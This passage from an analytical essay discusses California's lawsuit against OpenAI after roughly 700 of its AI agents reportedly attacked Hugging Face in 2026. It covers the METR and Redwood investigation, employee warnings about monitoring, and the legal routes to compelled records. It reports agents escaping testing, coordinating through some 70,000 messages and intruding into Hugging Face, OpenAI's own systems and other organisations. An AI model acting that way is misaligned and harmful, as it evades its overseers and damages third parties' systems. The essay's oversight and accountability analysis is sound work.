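METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) did more than any insider to establish how large the attack was. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Two were METR staff, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI later suspected three of its own researchers of leaking to Greenblatt. The investigators put the number of attackers at about 700 and found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. People had previously assumed there were one or two attackers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

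Investigators like these don't work for OpenAI, but they can read records that it would never publish. METR also stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers of a leaked file usually get less reassurance than this.

But OpenAI set many of the limits. The company defined the period of the incident as 7 to 13 July (Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators looked back as far as 26 June, according to Redwood Research's copy of the report (2026), but this still left out the activity in May and the employees' warnings. A reader who commented on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms of access "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the sort of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, by law if necessary.

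The investigators also studied how the agents behaved, not what managers had decided. OpenAI's own report did little to fill that gap. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) found in it "a distinct lack of self-reflection, especially about decision making and safety culture". The two employees' emails are about both of those subjects. OpenAI and METR told the public a great deal about what the agents did, but most of what the public knows about why OpenAI was not watching them more closely came from insiders.

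METR's work also depended on insiders who had permission to help, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact at OpenAI. An outside evaluator cannot navigate a company's records in six days unless someone explains them.

### What the insiders added

California would probably have sued even if the two employees had never spoken to the Times. Its investigation was under way, OpenAI had admitted the attack, and METR had documented it. The complaint would have been less detailed without METR. Without Hugging Face and OpenAI's announcement, there would probably have been no letter from 15 states, no subpoenas and no lawsuit, because almost nobody outside would have known about the attack.

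OpenAI deserves some credit for its disclosures, but it could not easily have kept quiet, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack and could have announced it. The incidents that stayed secret are better evidence of what a company discloses when no outsider knows.

Insiders may matter more as the case goes on. In the state's case against lead paint manufacturers, a California appeals court treated the manufacturers' knowledge of the danger as essential to proving public nuisance. If judges take the same approach to OpenAI, an email telling executives that the monitoring was inadequate would be among the most useful evidence California could have.

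Insiders have also given the state's lawyers some idea of whom to question. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026), summarizing the Times story, reports employees as saying that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions. They said Sam Altman was not deeply involved. A lawyer who knew only what OpenAI had published might have started with Altman.

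This is a weaker version of the trigger model, because the insiders made it much easier to ask for the right records but did not start the investigation.

### OpenAI's response

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognising when agents act against its instructions or goals. He added that the company would keep working constructively with the attorney general.

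He is right that other developers have had similar incidents, and Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed some. But their incidents do not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own monitoring. If several companies made false promises, California could sue all of them.

The improvements are harder to judge. Constantin reports that in late October OpenAI said it had run its new monitors on a replay of the Hugging Face attack and that they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. However, the engineers who built the monitors knew what this attack looked like, so the replay was a much easier test than a new attack would be. If the monitors would work as well on a new attack, they are a large improvement. The replay result might also help California argue that OpenAI could have had adequate monitoring in July.

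California and OpenAI disagree about whether the company cooperated. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI has not publicly rebutted that description in detail. It may have had good reasons to redact security information, but a list of what it handed over and withheld would help resolve the disagreement more than another assurance that it cooperated.

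California filed suit less than seven weeks after serving its September subpoena, though it could have asked a judge to enforce its subpoenas instead. The suit gives it the stronger tools of discovery. The state's lawyers argue that nobody knows the true extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been open about them. So the lawsuit is partly a way to get the records that the subpoenas failed to produce.

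### What discovery could add

Compelled records would still be worth having even with the employees' emails. Suppose the two had asked in March for more people to read the capability test results, and the agents escaped in July through a flaw that the extra readers would not have noticed. The emails would then show that executives were in a hurry, but not that they had ignored the danger that caused the attack.

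If the two asked for an alarm that went off whenever a test agent reached the internet, and an executive refused because it would delay a release, that would be close to ideal evidence for California. The Times story is consistent with either version. The full exchange, with dates and attachments, would probably show which is closer to the truth.

Discovery could show who heard about the message board in May and what they did. It could produce the records of all the incidents, along with the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke. In depositions, Brockman and Stuckey would have to say under oath whether they had read the warnings. None of this is likely to come out in another company report, and few employees could safely copy all the documents.

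### What could keep the records hidden

OpenAI can ask the judge to dismiss the case. It might argue that its safety statements were too general to mislead anyone, or that public nuisance law does not cover a risk to computer systems everywhere. The nuisance argument looks stronger, because courts disagree about how broadly this old law applies, whereas a published commitment to continuous monitoring is fairly specific. In California, a request to dismiss does not automatically halt discovery, so the state could get some records before the judge rules, unless the judge agrees to a pause.

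Congress could also intervene. Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic is still pending. A federal law that overrode state rules on testing might end part of the case.

The public seems most likely to miss the evidence through a settlement. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes an investigation of about a year and a half into OpenAI's restructuring. It ended in negotiated concessions, including a commitment to prioritise safety, rather than a trial. A similar deal now might improve OpenAI's testing but leave the emails unpublished. California could insist on publication, as the states did with the tobacco companies in 1998, but it might have to accept weaker terms on other issues.

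Even if the case continues, the judge will almost certainly issue a protective order. California could ask for looser terms for records of decisions, such as an email about a release date, than for technical material.

### Whether it takes a victim

The suit can be read as showing that discovery is now available against AI developers. The attorney general does not have to be a victim or represent one, and under the Unfair Competition Law the state can seek penalties for a misleading statement that injured nobody. California also complains about agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems, where the only obvious victim was OpenAI.

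The other reading is that a case still requires an incident with an identifiable victim. Every public step by the states came after the attack on Hugging Face. The other state suits against OpenAI are also based on alleged harm to people. Boone reports that at least eight states accuse ChatGPT of harming children or giving adults dangerous advice. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes Florida's case, which began on 1 June, before the attack, and also includes a public nuisance claim. So states have so far needed some incident to sue OpenAI, though not necessarily the one at Hugging Face.

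Both readings are partly right, because one is mostly about the law and the other is about what prompts officials to use it. The law lets Bonta sue over a false promise to monitor tests, but in practice the state didn't start looking for an attack until a victim noticed one.

A suit by four nonprofits may be a better test. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed on 12 November, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. It cites news reports of agents that attempted or carried out intrusions at several organisations, including a university library in New Mexico. None of the examples in its opening pages is an attack on the nonprofits.

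Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending its own resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission. If the nonprofits meet it, plaintiffs whom no agent has attacked could obtain discovery from five developers at once, though they would still be relying on incidents that happened to other people.

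A report about conduct that has not yet led to an incident would be a cleaner test of the trigger model. If the two OpenAI employees had written to Bonta in the spring, they could have attached their emails and the company's published commitment to continuous monitoring. He could then have investigated a possible false statement and subpoenaed the test records without waiting for a victim. Unlike their conversations with reporters, the letter would probably have been a protected disclosure. It is much less certain that his office would have acted on two emails about an obscure testing practice.
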